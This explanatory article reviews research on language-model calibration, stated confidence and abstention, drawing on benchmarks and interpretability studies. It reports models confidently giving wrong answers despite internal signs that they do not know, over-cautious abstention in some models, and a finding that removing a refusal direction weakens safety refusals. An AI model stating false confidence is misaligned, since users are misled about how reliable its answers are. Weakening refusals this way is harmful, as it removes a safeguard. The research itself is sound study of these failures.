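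The last column helps to tell these apart. The calibration error can't be smaller than the gap between average confidence and accuracy, so adding it to accuracy gives the highest average confidence the model could have stated. For Google's models, that maximum did not fall. Accuracy rose by 42 points from Gemini 1.5 Pro to 3.1 Pro Preview and the error fell by 37, roughly what higher accuracy with unchanged confidence would produce. The error for OpenAI's GPT-5 was 39 points lower than GPT-4o's, but its accuracy was only 23 points higher, so it must also have stated lower confidence.

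The exam exaggerates models' overconfidence in two ways. Contributors could submit a question only if leading models of the time failed it, so the oldest models in the table faced questions chosen partly because those models got them wrong. Some of the official answers are also wrong, and on those questions a model that is confident in the right answer is counted as overconfident. *HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a project from the Chinese company Alibaba, found 668 questions sound, revised 1,143 and left 689 as uncertain. On the text-only questions, the revisions raised accuracy by 8 to 12 points and cut calibration error by 7 to 10 points in the seven models tabulated. GPT-5.2's calibration error, for example, fell from 45 to 36.

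After the corrections, calibration error still ranged from 32 for Claude Opus 4.6 to 63 for Grok 4.1. The comparison between Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 is more encouraging, because Zhai and colleagues tested both in the same way. Opus 4.6 was 8 points more accurate and its calibration error was 14 points lower (32 against 46), so higher accuracy doesn't account for all of the improvement.

A model can have a high calibration error without making things up. Kalai and colleagues give the example of a model that always answers correctly but claims 0% confidence, which would have a calibration error of 100%.

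### Stated confidence and model size

Studies that compare models of different sizes under identical conditions show the same confusion between accuracy and self-knowledge. In *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models*, Shen (2026) asked 11 open models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters for an answer and a confidence from 0 to 100. The questions came from ARC-Challenge, which tests school science, and TruthfulQA, which is designed to elicit common misconceptions.

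Calibration improved steadily with size. In the Qwen2.5 family, the expected calibration error on the science test fell from 0.497 for the smallest model to 0.023 for the largest. But accuracy rose from 34% to 92% over the same range, while median stated confidence stayed between 80% and 100% for every model on both tests. Shen concludes that the larger models were better calibrated because their accuracy had risen to match their confidence, not because they had learned to hedge. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) similarly reports that assistants with 3 to 9 billion parameters state near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time, whether they are right or wrong.

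A better test is whether stated confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, and size helped less here. On TruthfulQA, Qwen's AUROC rose from 0.48 at 0.5 billion parameters to 0.63 at 14 billion, while the Llama family stayed close to 0.5, or chance level, at every size. The 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3 got 89% of the science questions right, but its stated confidence barely distinguished those answers from the wrong ones, with an AUROC of 0.51.

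Commercial models do better than this. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models three times each on 200 private multiple-choice questions. These included spatial puzzles, exact calculations, the wording of particular lines in well-known books, and facts a model cannot know, such as the colour of a certain kiosk in Madrid on a given day. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had the lowest Brier scores, at 0.103. A person with internet access and one minute per question scored 0.105. Guessing at random with 25% confidence every time would score 0.1875, and five of the 15 models did worse than that.

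ffrench-Constant and colleagues report that the larger model of each generation consistently had the lower Brier score. Their full results allow a check of whether the larger models were also better calibrated. Each cell gives the larger model first.

| Larger and smaller model | Accuracy | Brier score | Expected calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, Sonnet 4.6 | 76%, 69% | 0.103, 0.145 | 0.069, 0.096 |
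| Claude Opus 4.5, Sonnet 4.5 | 75%, 71% | 0.149, 0.183 | 0.141, 0.110 |
| Claude Opus 4.1, Sonnet 4 | 67%, 58% | 0.191, 0.251 | 0.124, 0.169 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, 3.1 Flash-Lite | 83%, 55% | 0.103, 0.367 | 0.086, 0.344 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, 2.5 Flash | 69%, 61% | 0.213, 0.227 | 0.198, 0.188 |
| GPT-5 (standard), GPT-5 Mini | 77%, 72% | 0.117, 0.131 | 0.067, 0.091 |

The larger model had the better Brier score in all six pairs, but it was also more accurate in all six, and a model that gets nearly everything right can have a low Brier score without much self-knowledge. The smaller model had the lower expected calibration error in two pairs, though in the Gemini 2.5 pair the difference was about the size of the variation between runs. Release date predicted calibration even less reliably than size did. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite was among the newest models tested but was by far the worst calibrated,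 worse than both of the older Gemini 2.5 models.

The best models are still overconfident on difficult work. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026), a preregistered study, found that models were overconfident on average, more so on hard tasks, and underconfident on the easiest ones. *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI* (2026) found that GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had calibration errors of only 0.033 and 0.022 on multiple-choice forecasts of scientific results, while every other model had an error of at least 0.2. On questions about whether a future advance was feasible, all of the models were overconfident, with errors from 0.16 to 0.31. Good calibration in one format didn't carry over to another, much as P(IK) had failed to carry over from trivia to story completion in 2022.

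*Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (2026) reports an extreme case, in which a frontier model estimated its chance of resolving each of 87 open conjectures in geometric analysis, a branch of mathematics. The average estimate was 61.7%, but the model solved only nine (10.3%). Its Brier score of 0.351 was worse than the 0.25 it would have got by saying 50% every time. The estimates still ranked the problems usefully, with an AUROC of 0.714. The model solved six of the 26 problems it rated at 70% or higher and three of the other 61. The sample is small, but the model was evidently much better at ranking the problems than at estimating its chances of solving them.

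### Whether reasoning improves stated confidence

A chain of thought can help a model detect that its steps don't add up or that it is reconstructing a date it never stored. *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence* (2025) tested whether reasoning models state their confidence more accurately than non-reasoning models, and found that they do. Both kinds of model had the same instructions to solve each question step by step, reason about how sure they were, and choose one of ten confidence levels from "almost no chance" to "almost certain". The test included questions that the reasoning models were no better at solving, so better answers alone don't explain the difference.

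More reasoning does not always help. In the ConfidenceBench results, GPT-5 had a Brier score of 0.141 at low reasoning effort, 0.117 at standard effort and 0.121 at high effort. Scores varied by 0.006 to 0.016 between runs, so the improvement from low to standard effort may be real, but nothing suggests a further gain at high effort. On Humanity's Last Exam, the average stated confidence of o1, which OpenAI built to reason at length, could have been as high as 91%, almost the same upper bound as GPT-4o's.

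*Reasoning about Uncertainty* (2025) found that longer reasoning made models more confident in answers they kept getting wrong. On questions that a model got wrong at every level of reasoning effort, going from low to high effort raised the calibration error by 7 percentage points for OpenAI's o3-mini and by 2 points for Claude. Since every answer in this group is wrong, the calibration error is the model's average confidence. Calibration can still improve overall, because reasoning may match confidence to success better on most questions while making models more confident in the errors that remain. The result still matters for abstention, because those remaining errors are the answers a model should withhold.

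### Why a small model can find it easier

In its summary of the work by Kalai and colleagues, OpenAI gives the example of the small model that knows no Māori and claims more generally that calibration takes much less computation than accuracy.

To give someone's birthday accurately, a model must have stored the date, but to be calibrated, it only needs its stated confidence to match how often it is right on questions of that kind. A model with no information about 1,000 people's birthdays can guess a date for each with 0.3% confidence and be almost perfectly calibrated while getting about three right.

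In Shen's experiments, the 1-billion-parameter Gemma 3 got 25.5% of the science questions right, with a calibration error of 0.687. Temperature scaling, which had worked for Kadavath and colleagues, reduced the error only to 0.262, and Shen proves that it couldn't have done much better. The method divides the log-odds of the stated confidence by a constant, where the log-odds of *c* are ln(*c* / (1 − *c*)). Any confidence above 50% has positive log-odds, which stay positive after the division, so the scaled confidence is also above 50%. If a model with such confidence is right less than half the time, its error can't fall below 0.5 minus its accuracy, which is 0.245 here.

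Platt scaling, which has one more adjustable number, solved the problem. It multiplies the log-odds by one constant and adds another, so it can push the confidence below 50%. With both constants fitted to 200 questions, the model's calibration error fell to 0.030. Adjusting two numbers was enough to make a very weak model well calibrated, though so small an adjustment could not have taught it the science.

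The corrected model's confidence still barely separated its right answers from its wrong ones. Its AUROC was 0.52, which neither method can change because both keep the answers in the same order. Its corrected confidence would be around 25% for most questions, so under any rule that penalises an error at least as much as it rewards a right answer, it should abstain almost every time, which would be honest but of little use. The 14-billion-parameter Qwen model gained much more from abstaining. It was wrong on 21.5% of TruthfulQA questions overall. With a confidence threshold chosen on separate questions, it answered 43.6% of the TruthfulQA questions and got 14.2% of those wrong.

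Even so, Shen could guarantee an error rate below 20%, with 95% confidence, for only three of the 22 combinations of model and test, all involving Qwen models with at least 7 billion parameters. No combination met a 10% limit, partly because 200 questions are too few to support such a strict guarantee.

The small model's advantage is therefore limited to cases where its ignorance follows an easily recognised boundary, such as a language it can't read, or where it fails so often that predicting failure is safe. Kadavath and colleagues' finding that small models' answers are easier to judge supports this. A larger model must tell apart questions that look alike, only some of which it can answer, so its improving self-evaluation scores are more impressive. But they don't imply that it makes fewer confident errors wherever its knowledge is patchy.

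### From being able to tell to saying so

All of these studies asked the model for its confidence or measured it. In ordinary use nobody asks, and a model that would have reported 30% confidence may answer without any warning. Whether it abstains depends on whether it uses its confidence to decide when to answer.

Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) tested this at Google DeepMind in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, using four-option versions of 1,000 SimpleQA questions. In the first round, a model had to choose an answer, and the researchers recorded the probability it gave to its choice. In a separate pass, the model rated its own confidence in words. The second round repeated the questions with a fifth option, to abstain. The prompt warned that some questions might have no correct option, although every question had one, and that it was better to be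 safe than sorry.

In the four models analysed (GPT-4o, Gemma 3 27B, an 80-billion-parameter Qwen model and a DeepSeek model with about 671 billion parameters), confidence in the first round predicted which questions the model would decline in the second. The effect was about ten times as large as that of the alternatives considered, such as features of the question's wording or how easily outside sources could answer it. The confidence that models expressed in words improved the prediction, even though it was a poorer guide to which answers were right. Raising or lowering the confidence signal inside Gemma also changed how often it abstained, so the link appears to be causal in that model.

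This is the best evidence that models that can tell when they don't know something will also say so, but it comes from prompts that urged caution. The researchers also left out a fifth model, Llama 3.1 70B, because it abstained on only 4% of the questions, too few to analyse. It received the same encouragement to be cautious as Gemma 3 27B and is more than twice its size. Kalai and colleagues found that GPT-5-mini declined more than half of the SimpleQA questions and o4-mini hardly any, although the two could answer about the same number. That also suggests that willingness to abstain doesn't simply follow from what a model knows.

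Information may also be lost at the earlier step, between a model's internal estimate of its accuracy and the confidence it states. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) found that models hold well-calibrated information about their own accuracy, but that this information is almost unrelated to the internal signal behind their stated confidence. Adjusting the stated confidence to match the internal estimate improved calibration by a factor of four to seven.

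Models can also withhold an answer without judging that they don't know it. In ConfidenceBench, GPT-5 Nano failed to give a usable answer to 18.7% of the questions, the highest share of any model. Across the 15 models, most of these failures were on questions about the exact wording of books, and most of those were refusals on copyright grounds. Claude models almost never refused. On facts they couldn't know, the stronger models picked an option and put their confidence at 25%, the figure the prompt gave for a random guess.

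## If a model has signs that it does not know, why does it answer anyway?

To study why a model bluffs, interpretability researchers record its internal activity as it responds, then change that activity to see whether the response changes. They have found signals that affect whether a model answers or declines. A model may bluff because these signals are wrong, or because they are right but too weak to stop it from answering.

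### Declining by default

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model released in October 2024, decides whether to answer. The researchers, at Anthropic, approximated the model with a network that is easier to interpret, built from 30 million "features", units that each respond to particular kinds of text. They labelled features by reading the text that activated them. They then traced which features influenced which others on a given prompt, and tested the explanation by strengthening or suppressing those features in Claude itself.

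Given the unfinished sentence "Michael Batkin plays the sport of", without the usual chat formatting, the model completed it with "Pickleball". When a user asked which sport Michael Batkin plays, the model apologised and said it could find no definitive record of him. A group of "can't answer" features caused the apology. Features that are active on almost any user message activate this group, so the assistant declines by default. Features that respond to unfamiliar names also make it more likely to decline.

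A question about the basketball player Michael Jordan activates features for Jordan. These activate "known answer" features, which suppress the "can't answer" features. Strengthening the "known answer" features on the Batkin question made the model name a seemingly random sport, in one case chess. Suppressing the same features on the Jordan question sometimes made it reply with words such as "Hypothetical" or "Underspecified".

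The default of declining fails when a name is familiar but the requested fact is missing. When asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, the model named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper that he did not write. When asked the same about Josh Batson, a less famous researcher and one of the study's authors, it declined. Several of the "known answer" features were active on the Karpathy question, though more weakly than on the Jordan question, and suppressing them strongly enough made the model decline. Recognising Karpathy's name had apparently switched off the default, although the model could not reliably name one of his papers. This may be one reason chatbots often invent references, since a researcher's name can be far more familiar than the titles of their papers.

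The study shows that this mechanism operates on a few prompts, but it does not show how often the mechanism causes errors. Lindsey and colleagues say their method gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that the cases they published are successes. Strengthening the unfamiliar-name features was not enough to make the model decline the Jordan question. Most interventions also had to be much stronger than the features' natural activity, which suggests that other parts of the model contribute.

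### Recognising a name

Researchers had already found similar features in smaller open models. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) asked two of Google's Gemma 2 models, with 2 and 9 billion parameters, for facts about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted a name as known if the model got at least two facts about it right and as unknown if it got them all wrong, and discarded the rest. They then looked for features that were active much more often on one group than on the other.

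The best features worked for all four kinds of name. One that marked unknown names responded to "Michael Joordan", the film "20 Angry Men" and the Beatles song "Turquoise Submarine". Strengthening it made the 2-billion-parameter model decline almost every question about unknown names, and could make it decline a question about a famous player. When the model could no longer produce this feature's pattern, it declined far less often. Strengthening the feature for known names reduced declining only slightly, but in one example it made the model invent an answer about a made-up player. To strengthen the features, Ferrando and colleagues added a signal about twice as large as the model's total activity at that point, so these effects show what the features can do when pushed this hard rather than how much they normally matter.

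The researchers found these features in the pretrained version of Gemma, but the features also affected how often the chat version declined to answer. Post-training therefore seems to have taught the model to decline based on a distinction it had already learned. Whether the model recognizes a name also affects how it recalls facts about it. Some of the model's attention heads, which are components that move information from one part of the text to another, fetch facts about a name. These heads attended less to the name when it was unknown or when the researchers strengthened the unknown-name feature.

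A model that can make this distinction does not necessarily report it. When Ferrando and colleagues asked the 2-billion-parameter model whether it was sure it knew a given film or player, it leaned towards "yes" even for unknown names, and steering its features changed this only slightly.

Recognising a name is also a crude test of knowledge, because a model may know one fact about a person and not another. Ferrando and colleagues therefore looked at questions that the chat version of an earlier 2-billion-parameter Gemma had answered. Another feature, active just before the answer, distinguished correct answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.73. In ordinary text, this feature activates on statements that something is undisclosed or unknown, such as the cause of a fire still under investigation. The model therefore had some internal signal that its answer might be wrong, but answered anyway.

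### How confident a model must be

Whether a model abstains when it has signs that it does not know depends on how much confidence it requires before answering. Kumaran and colleagues estimated this threshold for GPT-4o. In the first of four phases, GPT-4o had to answer four-option questions and got 63.7% right. When it could decline in the second phase, it got 30.0% right, got 13.4% wrong and declined 56.6%.

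The researchers fitted a curve relating GPT-4o's confidence in the first phase to whether it declined to answer in the second. The model was equally likely to answer or decline when its confidence was about 77%. The chance of declining fell gradually, by about 12 points for each extra 10 points of confidence.

Kumaran and colleagues tested whether GPT-4o was declining questions that looked hard, without using any estimate of its own chance of being right. They measured each question's difficulty by running GPT-4o on it 20 times with the options in different positions. Difficulty was a much weaker predictor of declining than confidence, and it added little once the analysis included confidence (p = 0.053). But confidence alone was not a strong predictor either, with a pseudo-R² of 0.106, where 0 means no better than assuming the same rate of declining for every question.

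GPT-4o's abstentions were also not very selective. Compared with the first phase, when it had to answer everything, it gave up about 53% of its right answers and avoided about 63% of its wrong ones. Its accuracy on the questions it chose to answer was 69.1%, only 5.4 points higher. Some of the lost right answers were probably lucky guesses, since each question had only four options.

In the fourth phase, the prompt told the model to answer only if its confidence exceeded a stated threshold, which ranged from 0% to 100%. GPT-4o declined more often as the threshold rose, but it was more cautious than the instruction required. The fitted rule for the threshold at which it was equally likely to answer or decline is

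threshold = 1.8 × confidence − 97.6,

with both in percentage points. With 80% confidence, GPT-4o was as likely to decline as to answer at a threshold of only 46%. Below about 54% confidence, the rule predicts that it would usually decline whatever the threshold. In this phase, confidence had about 20 times the effect of difficulty (1.09 against 0.05 in standardised units), and roughly the same effect as the threshold (1.03).

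The confidence required to answer varied widely between models and prompts. In the second phase, the four models' abstention rates ranged from 27% to 82%. In the fourth, Gemma 3 27B declined fewer than 5% of questions at thresholds below 80% when it received the same prompt as GPT-4o. Kumaran and colleagues had another model write 20 paraphrases of the prompt, and with 13 of them, Gemma declined more than 80% of questions at a threshold of 100%. They used the paraphrase that worked best, so Gemma's results in this phase show what it could do with favourable wording.

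### Pushing a model to answer or decline

In the third phase, the researchers tested causation by changing the model's internal activity. They needed access to that activity, so they used Gemma 3 27B instead of GPT-4o. They calculated the average difference in Gemma's activity between 25 questions it had answered correctly with high confidence and 25 it had answered correctly with low confidence. They then added this difference to Gemma's activity on 500 other questions, or subtracted it, a method called activation steering. The added signal was at most 6% of the size of the model's normal activity, much weaker than the one Ferrando and colleagues used.

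Without steering, Gemma declined 28.2% of the questions. The next table gives the results at the two extremes. The right and wrong shares are calculated from the reported answering rate and the accuracy on answered questions.

| Steering | Declined | Right | Wrong | Net score | Score if an error costs 3 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strongest push towards low confidence | 66.5% | 19.8% | 13.7% | 6 | −21 |
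| Strongest push towards high confidence | 7.0% | 49.9% | 43.1% | 7 | −79 |

The version pushed towards high confidence gave two and a half times as many right answers as the cautious version and three times as many wrong ones, so their net scores were almost the same. The cautious version does much better if wrong answers are penalised heavily, but declining every question would have scored 0 and beaten both.

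The intervention clearly changed Gemma's willingness to answer, but it is less clear that it did so by changing confidence. The researchers defined high confidence by the gap between the probability of the best option and the probability of declining, so their pattern partly encodes the choice to decline. They attribute 67% of the effect to probability moving from declining to the real options, but that shift is nearly the same thing as the outcome. The second-phase evidence avoids this problem because they measured confidence before declining was an option.

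In *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) looked for the parts of a model that determine whether it answers or admits ignorance. They studied ten open models from five families, with 3 to 14 billion parameters. Their unanswerable questions included open questions with no definite answer, questions about a passage that did not contain the answer, and multi-step questions that were missing a necessary document. Before the model wrote anything, they compared its score for the most likely first word of an answer with its score for the most likely first word of an admission of ignorance. The higher score matched what the model then did in 97.6% of cases.

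This difference, called the commit-abstain margin, was usually lower for unanswerable questions (average AUROC 0.81). Even so, the margin favoured answering on 27% of unanswerable questions on average, from 11% for the 9-billion-parameter Qwen 3.5 to 41% for the 4-billion-parameter Gemma 3.

To find the components responsible, Nguyen and colleagues put an adjustable gate on every attention head and on the other main processing blocks. They tuned the gates to widen the margin between answerable and unanswerable questions, then applied pressure to open or close them all. They classed a component as promoting commitment if its gate stayed open despite pressure to close, and as promoting abstention if its gate stayed closed despite pressure to open. In the median model, about 5% of components fell into one of these groups.

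A model processes text through a stack of layers, and the components that promoted committing to an answer tended to be in the earlier ones. On unanswerable questions, the push towards answering built up over roughly the first 80% of the layers, whether the model ended up wrongly answering or rightly declining. When the model declined, the signal turned sharply towards declining only after that point. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that models first commit to answering and then correct late, often by too little.

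Strengthening either group of components reduced one kind of mistake but increased the other. Without intervention, the models wrongly declined 32.0% of answerable questions and wrongly answered 29.6% of unanswerable ones. Strengthening the commitment components up to threefold lowered the first rate to 21.0% but raised the second to 41.8%. Strengthening the abstention components raised the first to 41.5% and lowered the second to 19.7%. The average of the two rates stayed within a point of 31% in both cases, so the intervention changed how readily the models answered but not how well they chose which questions to answer.

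The label "commitment-promoting" is also somewhat misleading, because removing those components caused far more switches from declining to answering (31.7%) than from answering to declining (3.4%). It also reduced the margin's AUROC by 0.17 on average, compared with 0.07 for removing random components. These components seem to help the model distinguish answerable from unanswerable questions as well as push it to answer.

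### Ambiguous, unknown and harmful requests

Models also decline requests that are ambiguous or harmful, and *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models* compares the internal signals behind the three kinds of abstention. The study mainly used Qwen3-4B, a small model that can reason before it answers. It used pairs of prompts that differed only in whether there was a reason to decline. For ambiguity, one question asked when "the 2006 film Casino Royale" came out and the other left out the year. For missing knowledge, one question asked who wrote *Pride and Prejudice* and the other substituted an invented novel. For harm, a request for a tutorial on picking a front-door lock was paired with a request for one on planning weekly meals.

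For each kind of request, the average difference in the model's activity across 64 pairs gave an "abstention direction", a pattern that the researchers could add or subtract. Adding it in the middle layers made the model decline more ambiguous and unknown questions. The model already declined all harmful requests, so that rate could not rise. For all three kinds of request, adding the pattern also made the model decline more questions that it should have answered, and subtracting it made the model decline less often.

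The three directions overlapped only slightly. Their cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones, was 0.19 between unknown and harmful, 0.16 between ambiguous and unknown, and 0.09 between ambiguous and harmful. Two random directions in a space of this size would typically have a similarity within about 0.02 of zero, but a model's activity isn't spread evenly over the space, so unrelated patterns might overlap more.

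Steering along the direction for unknown questions or the one for harmful requests also changed abstention on the other two kinds of request. Steering along the direction for ambiguity affected unknown questions but not harmful requests. In one example, the model's chain of thought stated that it did not recall a character called Susie Trenton. After the researchers subtracted the direction for harmful requests, the model made up the name of an actress and said she had played the character. Declining for ignorance and declining for safety therefore share only part of a mechanism. A developer who makes a model less prone to say "I don't know" in this way might also weaken its safety refusals.

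The study used another language model to judge whether the model declined to answer, but it didn't check whether the answers were correct. It therefore doesn't show whether steering made the model better at choosing which questions to answer.

### Model size and reasoning

Nguyen and colleagues' results cover two model sizes in each of five families. To predict whether a question was answerable, they trained a small classifier on the activity of the components they had found. The table shows how often the model's own preference was right and how often the classifier was right, averaged over the three sets of questions, with the smaller model first in each cell. The last column gives the difference between the two in percentage points, a rough measure of the information that the model held but didn't use.

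| Models (billions of parameters) | Model's own choice | Classifier's choice | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 (4, 9) | 65.5%, 69.7% | 82.9%, 85.5% | 17.4, 15.8 |
| Gemma 3 (4, 12) | 64.4%, 77.0% | 76.5%, 84.5% | 12.1, 7.5 |
| Llama 3.2 and 3.1 (3, 8) | 62.3%, 65.1% | 75.5%, 82.0% | 13.2, 16.9 |
| Ministral 3 (3, 14) | 71.4%, 75.3% | 81.5%, 82.9% | 10.1, 7.6 |
| Phi-4 mini and Phi-4 (4, 14) | 70.5%, 71.1% | 78.5%, 84.0% | 8.0, 12.9 |

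The larger model made better choices in all five families, though by less than a point in Phi's case. The classifier also did better with the larger model in each family, so larger models held more information about which questions were answerable. They did not consistently use more of it, since the gap between the classifier's performance and the model's own shrank in three families and grew in two. These models are small by current standards, and five pairs that differ in more than size can't establish a trend.

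The results may not apply to frontier reasoning models. Kumaran and colleagues tested models that had to reply with a single number and no chain of thought, and they call reasoning an open question. Nguyen and colleagues' margin depends on the first word of a response, which reveals little if the model begins with a long chain of thought. The best evidence on reasoning comes from Qwen3-4B, which responded to steering in almost the same way with reasoning switched on and off (the correlations were 0.94 for declining when it should and 0.93 for declining when it shouldn't). But Qwen3-4B is a small model, and the finding may not hold for systems that have had far more reinforcement learning.

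### Unwilling or unaware

Nguyen and colleagues describe hallucination as a failure of control rather than of knowledge, and the classifier is their best evidence. It chose correctly on an average of 81.4% of questions, against 69.2% for the models' own preferences, and it cut the share of answerable questions wrongly declined from 32.0% to 12.7%. The models' activity therefore contained information that would have improved the models' decisions. Part of the gain may come from training the classifier on labelled questions of the same three kinds, because the gain was smaller, at 6.9 points, on two unfamiliar sets of questions.

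The study covers questions that have no answer or lack the information needed to find one, which a model may be able to recognise from the wording or from a gap in the text. It doesn't cover wrong answers to answerable questions, which SimpleQA and similar tests count as errors. On answerable questions, Kumaran and colleagues found little sign of hidden knowledge. They trained a probe that used Gemma's activity just before it answered to predict whether the answer would be right. The probe's AUROC was only 0.59, slightly below the 0.62 for the confidence visible in Gemma's output. Gemma declined more often when its confidence was low, but its confidence was a poor guide to which answers were right.

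The Karpathy error also happened partly because the model misjudged what it knew. Its internal signals indicated that it could answer because the name was familiar. A model more willing to decline might have avoided the error, but it would also have declined questions about other familiar people that it could have answered correctly.

Willingness to answer explains much of the variation in how often models bluff, since the same instructions produced abstention rates from 27% to 82% and a rewording made Gemma far more cautious. For questions that are recognisably unanswerable, the evidence also supports the stronger claim that models have information they fail to act on. It supports that claim only weakly for ordinary facts, because a model that can't tell its right answers from its wrong ones can avoid errors only by also withholding many right answers.

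## Do larger and newer models decline to answer more often?

*Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable* (Nature, 2024), by Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues, found that early models often avoided questions, while larger models and those with more instruction tuning (post-training that teaches a model to follow requests) did so less and more often gave answers that sounded sensible but were wrong. The study compared older and newer models from three families: OpenAI's GPT, Meta's LLaMA, and BLOOM, an open model from an international research collaboration. It set questions of varying difficulty, including sums, anagrams, geography and science, and sorted the responses into correct, incorrect and avoidant. People who checked the answers to hard questions frequently missed the errors.

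Some of that early avoidance was probably not an admission of ignorance, since a model without instruction tuning may continue the text without addressing the question. The models also date from 2023 or earlier, before reasoning models existed. AA-Omniscience covers more recent models. By March 2026, Jackson and colleagues had published its results for more than 200 model versions, all given the same instructions.

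### How the questions were made and graded

The 6,000 questions cover 42 topics in six fields: business, law, health, software engineering, the humanities and social sciences, and science, engineering and mathematics. Jackson and colleagues chose fields where people already use language models and precise facts matter. These fields accounted for 44% of US wages in 2024.

An automated agent running on GPT-5 wrote the questions by turning facts from authoritative sources, such as official software documentation, into questions with short, exact answers. It then revised or discarded the ambiguous ones. For example, it narrowed a question about which case addressed remoteness of damage in contract law to one about a Privy Council case decided in 2020. It also dropped a question about when the Python 3.13 documentation was last modified, because that question tested knowledge of the source rather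 than the subject.

Jackson and colleagues also tested the questions on models from several leading developers to make sure the final set was hard, so the scores are a poor guide to how often a model errs in everyday use. They acknowledge two other possible biases. GPT-5's wording may suit other models in its family, and the questions are all in English, with many sources from English-speaking countries.

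Models answered without web search or other tools. At launch, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash graded the answers, because it agreed with human graders more closely than the three other models tested. The grading is strict about detail. If the reference answer for the heating value of a type of coal coke is 24.8 million Btu per short ton, "25" is partly correct and "28.0" is incorrect. For a question about a version of NumPy, a Python library, the grader is instructed to mark "1.5" as incorrect because the full answer is "1.5.0". Some of the errors that count towards the hallucination rate are therefore nearly correct answers.

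### The first results

In November 2025, only three of the 36 models tested had a net score above zero. Claude 4.1 Opus scored highest, at 4.8, followed by GPT-5.1 and xAI's Grok 4. Grok 4 and GPT-5 (at its high reasoning setting) were the most accurate, at 39%, but Grok 4 had a hallucination rate of 64% and GPT-5 had one of 81%. Claude 4.1 Opus got 36% right with a hallucination rate of 48%. These figures imply that GPT-5 answered about 49% of all questions wrongly, compared with about 39% for Grok 4 and 31% for Claude 4.1 Opus.

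Three Anthropic models had the lowest hallucination rates. Claude 4.5 Haiku, the smallest model in its generation, had the lowest at 26%, but it answered only 16% of the questions correctly. Claude 4.1 Opus had the best net score in law, software engineering, and the humanities and social sciences. GPT-5.1 had the best net score in business, and Grok 4 had the best in health and in science, engineering and mathematics.

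Google released Gemini 3 Pro days later. The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark* reported an accuracy of 53%, 14 points above the previous best, and a net score of 13. Artificial Analysis took the jump in accuracy as a sign that the model was very large. Gemini 3 Pro answered many more questions correctly than Gemini 2.5 Pro, but its hallucination rate was the same, 88%, so it was no more likely to decline when it lacked the answer.

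General capability was also a poor guide to net score. Jackson and colleagues compared net scores with their Intelligence Index, which at that time combined ten other tests of reasoning, coding and similar skills. MiniMax M2 and OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b did well on the index but poorly on AA-Omniscience because they rarely declined. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, an older model that trails recent ones on most tests, had a hallucination rate of 51% and a higher net score than the newer Kimi K2 Thinking. Repeating the comparison today would be partly circular because AA-Omniscience now makes up 15% of the index, with 10 points for accuracy and 5 for the hallucination rate, according to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*.

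### Size and the willingness to decline

Developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download, usually publish the number of parameters. Jackson and colleagues plotted accuracy and net score against that number for the open-weight models they tested. Accuracy clearly rose with size, but hallucination rates did not consistently fall, and size alone did not predict net score. Two of Nvidia's models, with 9 and 49 billion parameters, had better net scores than others of similar or greater size.

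The March 2026 figures show the same split more clearly. They include 13 versions of models whose names or descriptions give fewer than 2 billion parameters, and eight whose names give at least 300 billion. The small models answered between 1% and 7% of the questions correctly, and the large ones between 15% and 31%. Hallucination rates ranged from 32% to 97% among the small models and from 43% to 95% among the large ones.

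Comparing models within one family removes some of the differences between developers' methods. The next table uses the same March 2026 figures, with models listed from smallest to largest in each cell. The error rates and net scores are calculated from the published accuracy and hallucination rate. OpenAI and Anthropic don't publish the sizes of GPT-5 and Claude models, so those rows use the order in which the companies position them.

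| Family (billions of parameters) | Accuracy | Error rate | Hallucination rate | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 (4, 27, 122, 397) | 13%, 21%, 25%, 31% | 70%, 63%, 64%, 61% | 80%, 80%, 85%, 89% | −57, −42, −40, −30 |
| Llama 3.1 (8, 70) | 8%, 19% | 38%, 60% | 42%, 75% | −30, −41 |
| Gemma 3 (1, 4, 27) | 4%, 8%, 12% | 81%, 91%, 78% | 84%, 99%, 90% | −77, −83, −66 |
| gpt-oss (20, 120) | 16%, 22% | 79%, 72% | 94%, 91% | −64, −50 |
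| GPT-5 (nano, mini, full) | 18%, 24%, 41% | 46%, 41%, 49% | 56%, 54%, 82% | −28, −17, −8 |
| Claude 4.5 (Haiku, Sonnet, Opus) | 17%, 32%, 46% | 22%, 32%, 32% | 26%, 47%, 60% | −4, 0, 13 |

Accuracy rises with model size in all six families. The largest model also has a higher hallucination rate than the smallest in every family except gpt-oss. Because that rate can rise even when models don't bluff more, the error rate is a useful check.

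Claude 4.5 Opus had the same 32% error rate as Sonnet, but its accuracy was 13 points higher and the share of questions it declined or partly answered was about 13 points lower. Its higher hallucination rate may only reflect that it knew answers Sonnet withheld. Haiku's error rate was 22%, so Sonnet must have given wrong answers to many questions that Haiku declined, partly answered or got right. The same is true of Llama 3.1, where the 70-billion-parameter model got 60% of the questions wrong and the 8-billion-parameter model got 38% wrong. The larger model was more than twice as accurate but had a lower net score.

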